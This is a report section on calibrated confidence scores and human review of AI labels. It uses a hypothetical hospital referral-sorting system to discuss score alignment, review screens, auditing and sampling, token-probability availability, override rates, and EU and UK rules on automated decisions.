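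The more basic objection is that 0.90 no longer accurately states the label's chance of being correct. A clerk who relies on it has not agreed to accept a 20% risk of error, and cannot explain the decision honestly if a patient complains. Overstated confidence may also reduce people's trust in the system when they discover errors. Warren and colleagues revealed at the end of their experiment whether the answer was correct, and trust fell further among people who had seen a high confidence rating than among those who had seen a low one.

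In a high-stakes setting, these objections seem to outweigh a gain that depends on readers keeping the same habits. If clerks give good labels too little weight, the hospital can try to correct this without misstating the risk by showing the true number with an instruction, such as "accept this label unless the letter contains a clear reason against it".

Another way to fit the score to the reader keeps the score true. In 2023, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez showed that a calibrated score can fail even a perfectly rational user, because calibration doesn't account for what the user already knows. In an example with invented figures, the clerk first labels 300 letters without seeing the model's labels.

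| Score | Clerk's answer compared with the model's label | Letters | Model right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Same | 170 | 168 | 99% |
| 0.90 | Different | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| 0.60 | Same | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 0.60 | Different | 50 | 30 | 60% |

The score is perfectly calibrated, because the model is right on 180 of the 200 letters at 0.90 and 60 of the 100 letters at 0.60. But on the 80 letters where the clerk and the model disagree, the clerk does better to keep their own answer at 0.90 and defer to the model at 0.60, which gets 18 + 30 = 48 letters right. The more natural rule, deferring at 0.90 and not at 0.60, gets 12 + 20 = 32 right. This could happen if, for instance, some letters include a photograph that the clerk can see and the model cannot, so that the model gives a high score based on the text but is wrong about the patient.

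A rational clerk could in theory learn the better rule, but it contradicts what the score appears to mean. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez therefore propose aligning the score with the user's own confidence. A score is aligned if the chance that the label is right never falls as either the score or the user's own confidence in the label rises. The score in the table is not aligned, because when the clerk disagrees, this chance falls from 60% to 40% as the score rises.

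The hospital can align the score with the clerk's confidence by recalibrating it separately for each confidence level. Here the screen would wait for the clerk's answer, then show 0.40 for the 30 disputed letters that previously scored 0.90 and 0.60 for the other disputed letters. Following the score would then be the best policy. In a later experiment with an online card game, the same two researchers found that people made better decisions when the scores were better aligned with their confidence.

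An aligned score is still accurate, unlike an inflated one. It measures how often the model is right in a narrower set of cases, those with this score where the clerk disagrees with the model. The separate scores for children's letters used the patient's age in the same way. Aligning scores takes a lot of data, because the hospital needs checked letters for every combination of score and first answer. A rule fitted on one clerk's judgements also may not suit another clerk.

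### Adjusting to trust and self-confidence

Reviewers' trust in the model also changes from hour to hour, and the software can respond as they work. One sign of excessive trust is a high rate of accepting the model's labels. In every 100 letters from the 0.60 band, 40 labels are wrong, so a clerk who accepts 95 of the 100 labels corrects at most five errors. The software could then hide the label until the clerk has answered, or show an argument against it. For a clerk who rejects most labels in the 0.80 band, it could show an argument in favour of the label.

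The adjustment should concern particular letters rather than the model in general. The dermatologists who trusted the system more accepted more of its correct advice, but they also followed its wrong advice more often. A message that simply lowers trust would probably lead reviewers to follow less wrong advice but also to reject more correct advice.

Adjusting the review to a clerk's self-confidence is simpler, since clerks can report it with their first answer. The system could then show unsure clerks the reasons for the label and request a second opinion when a confident clerk disagrees with a high-scoring label. The staged puzzle experiment suggests that confident people are the least likely to change their minds, so showing them the label again may achieve little.

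U-Lens has a setting like this, where users say how well they know a topic and get simpler or more technical explanations. The experiment tested the whole system, so it does not show whether this setting helped.

A fixed rule for when to accept the AI's answer may work better than letting the person decide. For the 100-person puzzle experiment, the researchers calculated what would have happened if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far enough apart, and had otherwise kept the person's answer. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with the 60.5% that people achieved by weighing the same probabilities themselves. The 69.5% figure comes from reanalysing the same responses, so the rule would need to be tested in a new experiment. The rule resembles the sorting that the hospital already does with its threshold, so the hospital has a reason to get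 that threshold right before building a system that tracks its clerks' moods.

### A screen for the referral clerk

Suppose the model labels a letter "routine" with a score of 0.60, so the letter goes to review. The clerk first sees only the letter and chooses "urgent", "routine" or "can't tell". If the clerk chooses "can't tell", the letter goes to a senior nurse, who also answers before seeing the model's label. Otherwise, the screen shows the clerk the model's label, the sentence in the letter that supports it, and a line such as "of 100 checked letters like this one, 60 had the right label". If the clerk and the model disagree, the clerk gives a brief reason for the final choice.

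Showing reviewers information about the particular case, instead of the model's overall accuracy, is the best-supported part of this design. The 272-person experiment tested this directly, though not on clinicians. Stating the figure as a record of checked letters is a precaution against misreading, since a plain score led to equally good decisions. The results on the logic questions give some support for including the quoted sentence. Hiding the label at first has only indirect support and takes extra time, so the hospital should try it on some of the letters before requiring it. The evidence for sending the hardest letters to senior staff is a small simulation, but the choice also makes sense because a reviewer can correct the model's error only if they know better than the model.

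If the hospital also wants a quick check of the 600 letters in the top band, it can show the clerk the model's label immediately. The clerk then only needs to look for a clear reason against the label, and passes the letter on for a full review if there is one. Once the hospital has stored enough first answers from the lower bands, along with the correct labels, it can check whether the model's high scores are still accurate when a clerk disagrees.

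## Auditing a system that relies on confidence scores

The hospital set its threshold and designed its screen using measurements from one set of letters. These measurements go out of date if the model, the patients or the clerks change. An audit checks whether the scores still match how often the labels are right, whether the threshold still sends the right letters to a clerk, and whether the clerks still correct the wrong labels they are sent. A regulator, a patients' group or another hospital thinking of buying the same system may want to run the same checks, but they start with much less information.

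### What an outsider needs

An outside auditor first needs to know how the system produces its score, because each method has its own weak points. Agreement among repeated samples, for example, cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time. The auditor also needs to know what data the score was tested on, and who graded the data and when. The results should give the number of cases and errors in each score band for each subgroup. An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.026 across all letters would not reveal that one in five of the children's letters in the top band had a wrong label.

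The threshold should come with the name of whoever set it and the reasons for it. The hospital arrived at its threshold of 0.93 by weighting an error 20 times as heavily as a review and assuming that clerks catch 70% of the errors they read. Someone who would weight a delayed cancer diagnosis far more heavily can object only if the hospital has published those assumptions. An outsider also needs the model version, since results for one version may not hold for the next.

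Chatrath and colleagues propose reporting much of this in a "deployment profile", which covers the review rule, the accuracy achieved and its margin of error, the amount of human review, the cost, and the assumptions behind the result. The assumptions should be prominent, especially any about how well reviewers perform, such as the 90% success rate assumed in their clinical study.

Summary figures cannot replace results for individual cases. When Zhang and colleagues averaged confidence over each combination of task, model and prompt, the correlation between stated confidence and internal probabilities was 0.48, compared with 0.135 across individual questions. A supplier could truthfully report the higher figure to a hospital that needs to sort letters one at a time, even though the lower figure is more relevant to that task.

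Suppose the hospital buys its labelling system from a supplier, which uses a model hosted by a large developer. The table shows roughly what each party could expect to get, though contracts differ.

| Item | Patient | Hospital | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the system produces the score | Rarely | If the supplier explains it | If the supplier agrees |
| Test data | No | A summary from the supplier, plus the hospital's own tests | Whatever the hospital or supplier shares |
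| Results by band and subgroup | No | Yes, if it checks enough letters | From the hospital |
| Threshold and who set it | Rarely | Yes, unless the supplier fixed it | From the hospital |
| Model version | No | Often only a product name | Often only a product name |

A hospital can test a score even if the supplier keeps the method secret, because the test only compares scores with correct answers. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing stated confidence this way, on examples set aside in advance, before it controls any decisions. But the hospital still would not know whether the supplier had altered the scores to steer readers or would use the same method next month. The contract should therefore require the supplier to announce changes and allow the hospital to publish its own test results.

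### Which models return token probabilities

To compare the supplier's score with the model's token probabilities, an auditor needs a model that returns those probabilities. Developers' documentation calls them "logprobs" because the software returns their logarithms. Customers request them through the developer's API, the interface that connects their own software to the model.

OpenAI's most capable models no longer provide token probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, customers have to remove the logprobs settings from a request unless they switch the model's reasoning off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so they can't provide these probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run without reasoning, but this may lower the quality of the answer on a difficult letter.

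The same rule applies to temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks its tokens. Temperature affects scores based on agreement among repeated samples, because agreement depends partly on that randomness. With a reasoning model, the hospital cannot choose the temperature or hold it constant between audits.

Google introduced logprobs on its Vertex AI service in July 2025. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, presented them as the end of the "black box". A year later, newer Gemini models had stopped returning them. J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug in the Google developer forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, and was told that it was intended and that models in the 3 series no longer return logprobs. Google Cloud's *Generate content with the Gemini API* still lists the logprobs settings without naming the models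 that support them, so a customer of the newer Gemini 4 would have to send a test request to find out whether it returns logprobs.

Anthropic offers an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists logprobs among the settings that this interface ignores, usually without an error message. A hospital that used the interface to switch from OpenAI to Claude could lose its confidence scores without warning. Anthropic recommends the interface mainly for trying out its models and directs customers to its own API for full features, so the list does not show whether that API returns logprobs.

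| Model | Token probabilities, late 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, according to J_Kvt |
| Gemini 3 series | No, according to the forum reply |
| Gemini 4 | Not stated in Google's API reference |
| Claude, through the OpenAI-compatible interface | No |
| Open models that an organisation runs itself | Yes |

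Losing access to token probabilities matters less for reasoning models, whose answer tokens tend to get high probabilities anyway. But it means customers of the strongest models have to rely on the model's stated confidence, repeated sampling, or an estimator trained on their own checked outputs. A hospital that wants token probabilities may have to accept a weaker model.

### Scores that disappear and models that change

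Developers have already lost scores that their systems used. *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* describes software that sorted text with two preview models until the day of the post, when Google's service began rejecting its requests for logprobs. *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* reports the same problem with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which began overnight with no change to the code. J_Kvt could use logprobs with that model, so Google may have restored them, or access may differ between accounts.

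OpenAI's customers have reported similar trouble. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer asks whether the feature will return and what else could serve as a confidence score. *GPT-5.1/5.2* describes an attempt to use token probabilities as confidence scores for labels, much as the hospital might. The models returned the probabilities for ordinary text, but returned an empty list when the developer required answers in a fixed format. This is a problem for software that sorts cases, which usually needs a fixed format.

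These individual forum complaints do not record harm to anyone, but they show that a system needs a rule for missing scores. If the software treats an empty score as a pass and a change by the supplier stops the scores, every letter will go through unread. The hospital should send any letter without a score to a clerk.

A change of model is harder to notice than a missing score because the system still returns scores. Some model names are aliases that the developer can point to different models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, for instance, a request for "gpt-5.6" goes to the model gpt-5.6-sol. Older OpenAI models also have names that include a release date, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20. But the default version listed in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* is "gpt-6-astra", so an auditor cannot confirm from a log with only this name that the same model was in use in March and in September. Google's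 API returns the model version in a field worth storing, although the example in its documentation has no date either.

Developers also retire models. OpenAI announced that gpt-5.2-chat-latest would shut down on 10 August 2026. After the shutdown, an auditor could not rerun a decision from that spring. Even while a model is available, rerunning it may give a different answer. Google Cloud states that it does not guarantee identical outputs for identical requests, even when the customer fixes the seed, a number that controls the random choices.

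The hospital can look for unannounced changes by rescoring the same 200 stored letters every week. Individual scores will vary a little, but a shift in the average suggests that the model or the scoring method has changed. The hospital can also count how many new letters fall into each band. With 1,000 letters a week, chance moves the top band's share by about three percentage points either way, so a jump from 60% to 70% would be obvious in the first week. Neither check requires anyone to grade letters, but both would miss a new kind of letter that the model mislabels with its usual high confidence.

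### What to log for each case

Since the hospital cannot count on recreating an old output, it has to store what an auditor will need.

| Record | Use in an audit |
|---|---|
| Input, or a reference to it | Grading the case again |
| Output, with any explanation on the screen | Comparing it with the correct answer |
| Raw score and displayed score | Checking the recalibration rule and finding altered scores |
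| Threshold at the time | Confirming that the case went to the right place |
| Model version, instructions and settings | Linking a rise in errors to a change in the system |
| Reviewer's judgement before and after seeing the output | Finding out whether the output changed the reviewer's mind, and whether it should have |
| Time spent | Finding cases that nobody could have read |
| Final outcome | Finding errors that got through |

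*Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) recommends a similar log for medical systems, recording the model's confidence and explanation, the threshold and the final decision. It leaves out the reviewer's first judgement, without which an auditor can't tell whether a clerk agreed with the model independently or deferred to it. The hospital's screen already collects a first judgement for letters below the threshold, so the hospital only has to save it.

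Auditors need a longer log for an agent, because its final message may not show where it went wrong. Chatrath and colleagues kept each agent's tool calls, retrieved information, calculations and intermediate work.

"Final outcome" is the hardest record to get. The doctor at the first appointment could note whether the label was right, which would eventually cover nearly every letter with little extra work. But if a "routine" label was wrong, the note might come months too late for the patient. The doctor also knows more than the letter contained. If the letter gave no sign of cancer, "routine" may have been the correct label even though the patient turned out to have cancer, and counting it as an error would overstate the model's error rate.

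The log creates a privacy risk because the hospital would store a second copy of about 52,000 referral letters a year in a system that auditors and perhaps the supplier can open. The hospital can reduce this risk by storing a reference to the patient's record instead of a copy, keeping full text only for the cases in an audit sample, and deleting entries after a fixed period. Each of these steps limits later audits. For instance, if the family doctor corrects the record, a reference no longer leads to the text that the model read.

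Checking calibration for subgroups also requires sensitive details such as age or the need for an interpreter. Removing them from the log would protect patients' privacy but hide the errors in the children's letters. It may be better to keep these details in a separate file that only the audit team can link to the log.

The clerks lose privacy too, because the log records how fast they work and how often the model disagrees with them. If managers use the timings for discipline, clerks can simply leave each letter open for longer. The hospital could give auditors a code for each clerk instead of a name, and use the timings only to look for problems in the process. (Some of these records may also be a legal duty.)

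### Checking the outputs that nobody reviews

The log doesn't record the correct answer for most accepted outputs, because nobody has checked them. In the hospital's top band, 600 letters a week go through unread and 5% of their labels are wrong. If the error rate rose to 10%, 60 wrong labels a week would get through instead of 30. Clerks would see no difference in the letters they review, and few patients would know to complain.

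The hospital therefore has to draw a random sample of accepted letters and have someone grade them. How many it needs depends on the size of the change it wants to detect. With *p*<sub>0</sub> as the normal error rate and *p*<sub>1</sub> as the higher one, the usual approximation is

*n* = (*z*<sub>α</sub>√(*p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)) + *z*<sub>β</sub>√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)))² / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>)².

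For a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, *z*<sub>α</sub> is 1.645. For an 80% chance of detecting the higher rate (80% power), *z*<sub>β</sub> is 0.842. To distinguish 10% from 5%, the hospital needs

*n* = (1.645 × 0.218 + 0.842 × 0.300)² / 0.05² ≈ 150.

At 50 letters a week, this takes three weeks. Over that time, the top band would contain about 180 wrong labels instead of 90.

The formula slightly overstates how well the audit performs because the hospital can only count whole letters. If the hospital treats 13 or more wrong labels out of 150 as an alarm, the false-alarm rate is about 4% and the chance of detecting the rise is about 75%. Lowering the limit to 12 raises these figures to 7% and 83%.

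Other changes take longer to detect.

| Change in error rate | Letters needed | Weeks at 50 letters a week |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10%, all letters in the top band | 150 | 3 |
| 5% to 10%, when graders miss 30% of the errors | 220 | 4 to 5 |
| 5% to 7%, all letters in the top band | 820 | 16 to 17 |
| 20% to 30%, children's letters only | 110 | 13 |

The children's letters take 13 weeks because a random sample of 50 letters from the top band includes only about eight of them. The hospital can shorten this time by sampling more children's letters, as long as it weights the results when it calculates the error rate for the whole band.

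In the second row, the graders miss 30% of the errors, so an error rate of 5% looks like 3.5% and a rate of 10% looks like 7%. The hospital would underestimate its errors and need more letters to notice a change. Two experienced people should grade each letter without seeing the model's label, and a third should settle disagreements.

At the earlier cost of 5 per review, checking 50 letters a week would cost 250 with one reviewer per letter and 500 with two. Both are far less than the extra 3,000 a week that the rise in errors would cost the hospital (30 errors at 100 each). If the rise is real, the cost rule now favors reviewing the top band as well, because its calibrated score is 0.90, below the threshold of 0.93. Each review there saves 7 on average (0.10 × 0.7 × 100) and costs 5. The hospital should then send all 600 letters to clerks until it has fixed the problem, if they have time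 to read them.

The hospital should confirm a first alarm before acting on it, for example by grading a few hundred more letters that week. If it runs the test every three weeks, or about 17 times a year, a 5% false-alarm rate gives it a 58% chance of at least one false alarm in that year even if nothing changes.

### Testing the reviewers

The clerks' catch rate of 70% is so far an assumption. Sampling accepted letters can't test it, because the clerks read the other 400. The hospital can measure it by giving the clerks letters with known errors or by having a second person review the same letters.

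In the first method, the hospital adds old letters with wrong labels to the clerks' normal work. These labels should be the model's own past errors, shown with the scores and quoted sentences that appeared at the time. If someone just swaps "urgent" for "routine", the quoted sentence may contradict the label, which makes the error too easy to find. Even real errors from the archive may be too easy to find, because the archive contains only errors that somebody noticed. The measured catch rate is therefore probably a little too high.

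The tests must not put patients at risk. The hospital should never attach a wrong label to a current patient's letter, because a clerk might miss it and the software might fail to restore the right one. A test letter should be a copy of an old one, with names and other identifying details replaced. The booking system should reject it whatever the clerk decides, and if the clerk tries to phone the family doctor, the screen should show that the letter is a test. Clerks should know that the hospital uses test letters, but not which ones they are.

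Ten test letters a week add only 2.5% to the clerks' pile. After ten weeks, the hospital has 100 results. If clerks corrected 70 of the labels, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points. If four clerks share the letters equally, each has seen only 25, and the margin for each clerk is about 18 points. The results can show that the process is failing, but they are too uncertain to rank individual clerks. Showing clerks the correct answer afterwards also gives them some of the feedback that their ordinary work lacks.

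The second method uses real errors in current letters. A second reviewer reads a random sample of letters that clerks have already handled, without seeing the model's label, the score or the clerk's decision. If the reviewer and the clerk disagree, a senior clinician decides, without knowing who gave which answer. The sample has to include letters where the clerk accepted the label as well as those where the clerk changed it. If it included only changed labels, the hospital would find the clerks' wrong corrections but not the errors they missed.

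Fifty of these letters a week would contain about 16 wrong labels from the model, so ten weeks would provide about 160. The margin of error for a catch rate of 70% would then be about 7 percentage points. If each person independently missed 30% of the errors, both people would miss 9%, and those errors would remain hidden. The true share is probably higher, because a letter that misleads one person is likely to mislead another. The senior clinician should therefore also read some of the letters on which the first two agreed.

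The methods complement each other because the hospital knows the answers to the test letters in advance, while second reviews cover the errors the model makes now. A large gap between the two catch rates would suggest that the test letters are too easy or that the second reviewers are missing errors.

### Why a low override rate proves little

Many organisations would find it easier to count how often reviewers reject the model's output. They can calculate this override rate without knowing the correct answers, and a fall can look like evidence that the model has improved or that people have learned to trust it. But the figure can be very misleading, as in the study by Yu and colleagues, which reports that a new scoring method reduced overrides from 87.64% to 33.29% and presents this as a large improvement in agreement between AI and clinicians.

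No clinician overrode anything in the study. The researchers had the language model Qwen 2.5 write diagnoses for 6,689 cardiovascular cases from a Boston hospital's records of 2001 to 2012. For each diagnosis they calculated

*S* = *w<sub>c</sub>* × confidence + *w<sub>s</sub>* × similarity + *w<sub>l</sub>* × length,

and counted an override whenever *S* fell below a threshold. Confidence is the model's own estimate, similarity measures how closely the diagnosis resembles the one in the patient's record, and length rewards diagnoses of 30 to 100 characters. The weights and the threshold depend on how clear the model rated its own explanation. The override rate fell because the researchers adjusted the thresholds and other parts of the scoring over several rounds. They could have brought it to zero by setting every threshold to zero.

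The published weights allow a confident diagnosis to pass even if it hardly resembles the recorded one. If the model rates its explanation as highly transparent, the weights for confidence, similarity and length are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.55. A diagnosis of the right length with a confidence value of 0.9 gets 0.45 + 0.2 = 0.65 from confidence and length alone, so it passes even with a similarity of 0.1, the minimum the method allows.

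The study also reports an override rate of 99.3% for diagnoses with stated confidence of 70% to 79% and 1.7% for those with 90% to 99%. It presents this as strong support for the view that calibrated scores increase clinicians' trust, but confidence makes up 40% to 60% of the weight in the formula, which almost guarantees a strong relationship between confidence and overrides. (The paper gives the 1.7% as 390 of 2,298 cases, which would be 17%. Its overall total implies about 40 cases, so 390 is probably a misprint.) The study does not report what share of accepted diagnoses were correct.

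The method could not work in this form with a new patient either, because the similarity term requires the correct diagnosis. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the model rated its own transparency, and they plan to compare the formula's overrides with those of physicians. Until then, the 33% reflects where they set their thresholds. Their study and the clinical study by Chatrath and colleagues both used stored cases and had no reviewers, so neither can replace an audit of a system in daily use.

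An override rate based on real decisions is also ambiguous. Suppose the hospital's clerks change 40 of the 400 labels they review, a rate of 10%. If only 40 labels were wrong, the clerks may have corrected every error, but 128 of the 400 are wrong, so they missed at least 88. A clerk who approves every label without reading it has an override rate of zero.

The override rate also depends on how many letters are reviewed, even when the model and the clerks stay the same. If perfect clerks review the 200 lowest-scoring letters, they change 88 labels, or 44%. If they review all 400 letters below 0.93, they change 128, or 32%, and if they review all 1,000, they change 158, or 15.8%. A hospital could therefore report a steep fall in its override rate just because it raised its threshold and sent more letters to review.

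A sudden change in the override rate is still worth investigating. It may mean that the model has changed, a new clinic has started sending letters, or the clerks are short of time. To find out whether the process is working, the hospital needs the catch rate, the share of correct labels that clerks change, and the error rate among the letters that nobody reads.

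## What the law requires of human review and disclosure

The law requires some of the records that help an auditor and, in some cases, the human review itself. The rules differ between countries, and several of the most detailed ones do not apply yet.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts most of its duties on high-risk systems, which come in two groups. The first covers uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, deciding on public benefits or selecting job applicants. The second covers AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as many medical devices. The hospital's system could belong to the second group if it counts as a medical device. Six of the Act's articles matter most for confidence scores and human review.

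| Article | Who has the duty | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Supplier | Build the system so that it automatically logs events throughout its lifetime |
| 13 | Supplier | Provide instructions that cover accuracy, limitations and how to interpret the output |
| 14 | Mainly the supplier | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively |
| 15 | Supplier | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy and declare it in the instructions |
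| 26 | Organisation using the system | Assign competent overseers, monitor the system and keep its logs |
| 86 | Organisation using the system | Explain the AI's role in a decision to an affected person who asks |

None of these rules requires a confidence score on each output, calibrated or not. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires suppliers to state the level of accuracy the customer can expect and the metrics used to measure it. The hospital's supplier could apparently meet this duty by declaring that 84.2% of labels are right. The supplier has to report performance for particular groups of people only "when appropriate", so it might omit the high error rate in the children's letters.

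If the supplier chooses to display a score, the score is part of the output, and the instructions must include, where applicable, the information customers need to interpret that output. The instructions must also be correct, so a supplier that states in them that 0.80 means an 80% chance of being right, when the real figure is 60%, would probably be in breach. On this reading, the Act regulates what suppliers claim about a score but allows them to sell a system without one.

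According to the European Commission, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the supplier to enable overseers to understand the system's limitations, override its output and stop it, as far as this is appropriate and proportionate. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system makes recommendations to people. The Act sets a number of reviewers only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though lawmakers can exempt police, border and asylum authorities.

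The awareness duty is hard to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on suppliers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The hospital's supplier can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides how many letters a clerk has to read in an hour. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that there are no clear standards yet for judging whether oversight is effective or whether an overseer recognises automation bias. Even a reliable test of awareness might be of little use, because in the photograph experiment, most people who learned that the AI's scores were wrong recognised the problem, but their decisions hardly improved.

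The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the hospital's own duties. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and it must monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities. A rise in errors among unread letters could be such a reason, but the Act does not specify how many accepted outputs an organisation should check to detect such a rise.

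The hospital must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them and no other law provides otherwise. This duty covers logs that the system generates, so it does not clearly extend to the clerk's first judgement or the patient's outcome, which an auditor would also want. Six months may also be too short, since a doctor might not discover a wrong "routine" label until later.

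### When the duties start

Most of these duties were originally set to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before that date because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The high-risk requirements, including Articles 12 to 15 and 26, now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A lender's system for assessing loan applicants would therefore have to meet them eight months before AI in a medical device.

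If a supplier starts selling a high-risk system before the relevant date, the duties apply only once the system's design changes significantly. Replacing the underlying language model could well be such a change. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed significantly.

The duties for medical devices may also become lighter. The regulation allows the Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for AI in regulated products where product law already gives equivalent protection, and requires it to specify these cases by 2 August 2027. Article 26 is not one of these, so the hospital would keep its duties under that article even if its supplier lost some.

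Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026 because the regulation did not postpone the chapter it belongs to. But it gives a right to explanation only for decisions based on high-risk systems, and the regulation postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk. A lender may therefore tell an applicant who asks for an explanation today that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027.

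Two other changes matter to organisations that use scores now. Since 27 July 2026, suppliers and users of any AI system have had to support their staff's AI literacy, though they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Teaching clerks what a score of 0.80 means would be an obvious way to do this. The regulation also allows organisations to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Without such a rule, organisations can find it difficult to check lawfully whether a score is equally well calibrated for different ethnic groups.

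### Decisions without a person

Until the high-risk duties apply, the EU's main rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU Court of Justice reads Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains. Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, recommends the GDPR as a guide for organisations planning human oversight.

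There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises the decision must contain suitable safeguards. If the decision uses sensitive data, including health data, the organisation can rely only on explicit consent or on a law that serves a substantial public interest, and safeguards are required in both cases.

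This affects any system that uses a threshold, because nobody reads the outputs above it. The hospital accepts 600 labels a week because their scores are high. If a "routine" label alone determines that a patient with suspected cancer waits for months, the effect is hard to deny as significant. The cost rule would not be a defence, since Article 22 has no exception for when review costs more than it saves.

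The hospital could reduce the problem by adopting the mixed policy suggested earlier, in which clerks read every letter labelled "routine" and use the score only to choose which "urgent" labels to check. An "urgent" label on a letter that no clerk has read is easier to defend under Article 22, because the patient gets an early appointment and has little to contest.

### The SCHUFA judgment

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), CJEU case C-634/21, shows that Article 22 sometimes applies even when a person formally makes the decision. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and passes the result to banks and other companies. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified only as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data. It gave her the score and a broad outline of the method, but refused to disclose the factors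 and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that its customers made the decisions.

The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was insufficient. In those circumstances the score played a determining role, so Article 22 covered the scoring even though the bank made the loan decision afterwards.

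The Court was concerned that companies could avoid Article 22 by splitting the scoring and the final decision between them. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank could not explain it because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates the score. The judgment makes such scoring unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies. The German court seriously doubted that national law provided a valid exception, because the law regulated the use of scores but not their production.

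Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, observes that the Court relied on the German court's description of the lender's behaviour. So the same score could be a decision at one bank but only evidence at another where staff often depart from it.

We should be careful in applying the judgment to confidence scores, because SCHUFA's score is a prediction about a person, whereas a confidence score estimates whether an output is right. The output itself, such as the label "routine" or a recommendation to refuse a loan, is closer to SCHUFA's score. The confidence score matters because it affects how strongly the reviewer draws on that output, and because no one reviews an output that scores above the threshold.

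### A reviewer who nearly always agrees

Suppose a clerk reads the 400 letters below the threshold and changes ten labels. The clerk has followed the model in 97.5% of cases, which sounds like "almost all", although the Court did not set a percentage. Such a high rate of agreement could mean either that the clerk is careless or that the labels are right.

If confidence scores are calibrated, they can help tell these apart. The table shows how often a reviewer would agree with the model in each of the hospital's bands, assuming the reviewer never changes a correct label.

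| Score | Catches every error | Catches 70% of errors | Accepts every label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95% | 96.5% | 100% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 86% | 100% |
| 0.60 | 60% | 72% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 65% | 100% |

Even a perfect reviewer would agree with the model 95% of the time in the top band, so agreement there is weak evidence of independent judgment. But a reviewer who agrees with nearly every label in the lowest band is clearly relying on the model. The clerk who changed ten of the 400 labels missed at least 118 of the 128 errors among them. A hospital in that position would find it hard to argue that the clerk, rather than the model, was making the decisions.

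The evidence is even better if the screen hides the label until the clerk has answered, because the stored first answers could show a court that the clerk reached the same label without using the model. The judgment does not approve either kind of evidence for this purpose, but both bear directly on how strongly the decision depends on the model.

The hospital should also count "routine" and "urgent" labels separately. The finding in the SCHUFA case concerned insufficient scores and refusals, the outcomes that harm people. A clerk who often changes "urgent" to "routine" but never the reverse may have an ordinary overall agreement rate while accepting every "routine" label, the one that disadvantages patients.

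### The UK test of meaningful involvement

The United Kingdom has replaced Article 22 in its version of the GDPR. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated when there was "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics).

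The new rules apply only to decisions made on or after 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes them as a move from a general prohibition with exceptions to permission with safeguards. The safeguards are information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention on request, and a way to contest the outcome. A lender can therefore refuse a loan automatically in many cases where the EU rule would require one of its exceptions to apply. The change helps hospitals less, because the Act keeps narrower conditions for decisions that use health data and other sensitive information.

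*Automated individual decision-making* (2018), a separate provision amended by the 2025 Act, applies the same test of human involvement to police and other law-enforcement bodies. Under this provision, a decision counts as significant only if it affects the person adversely.

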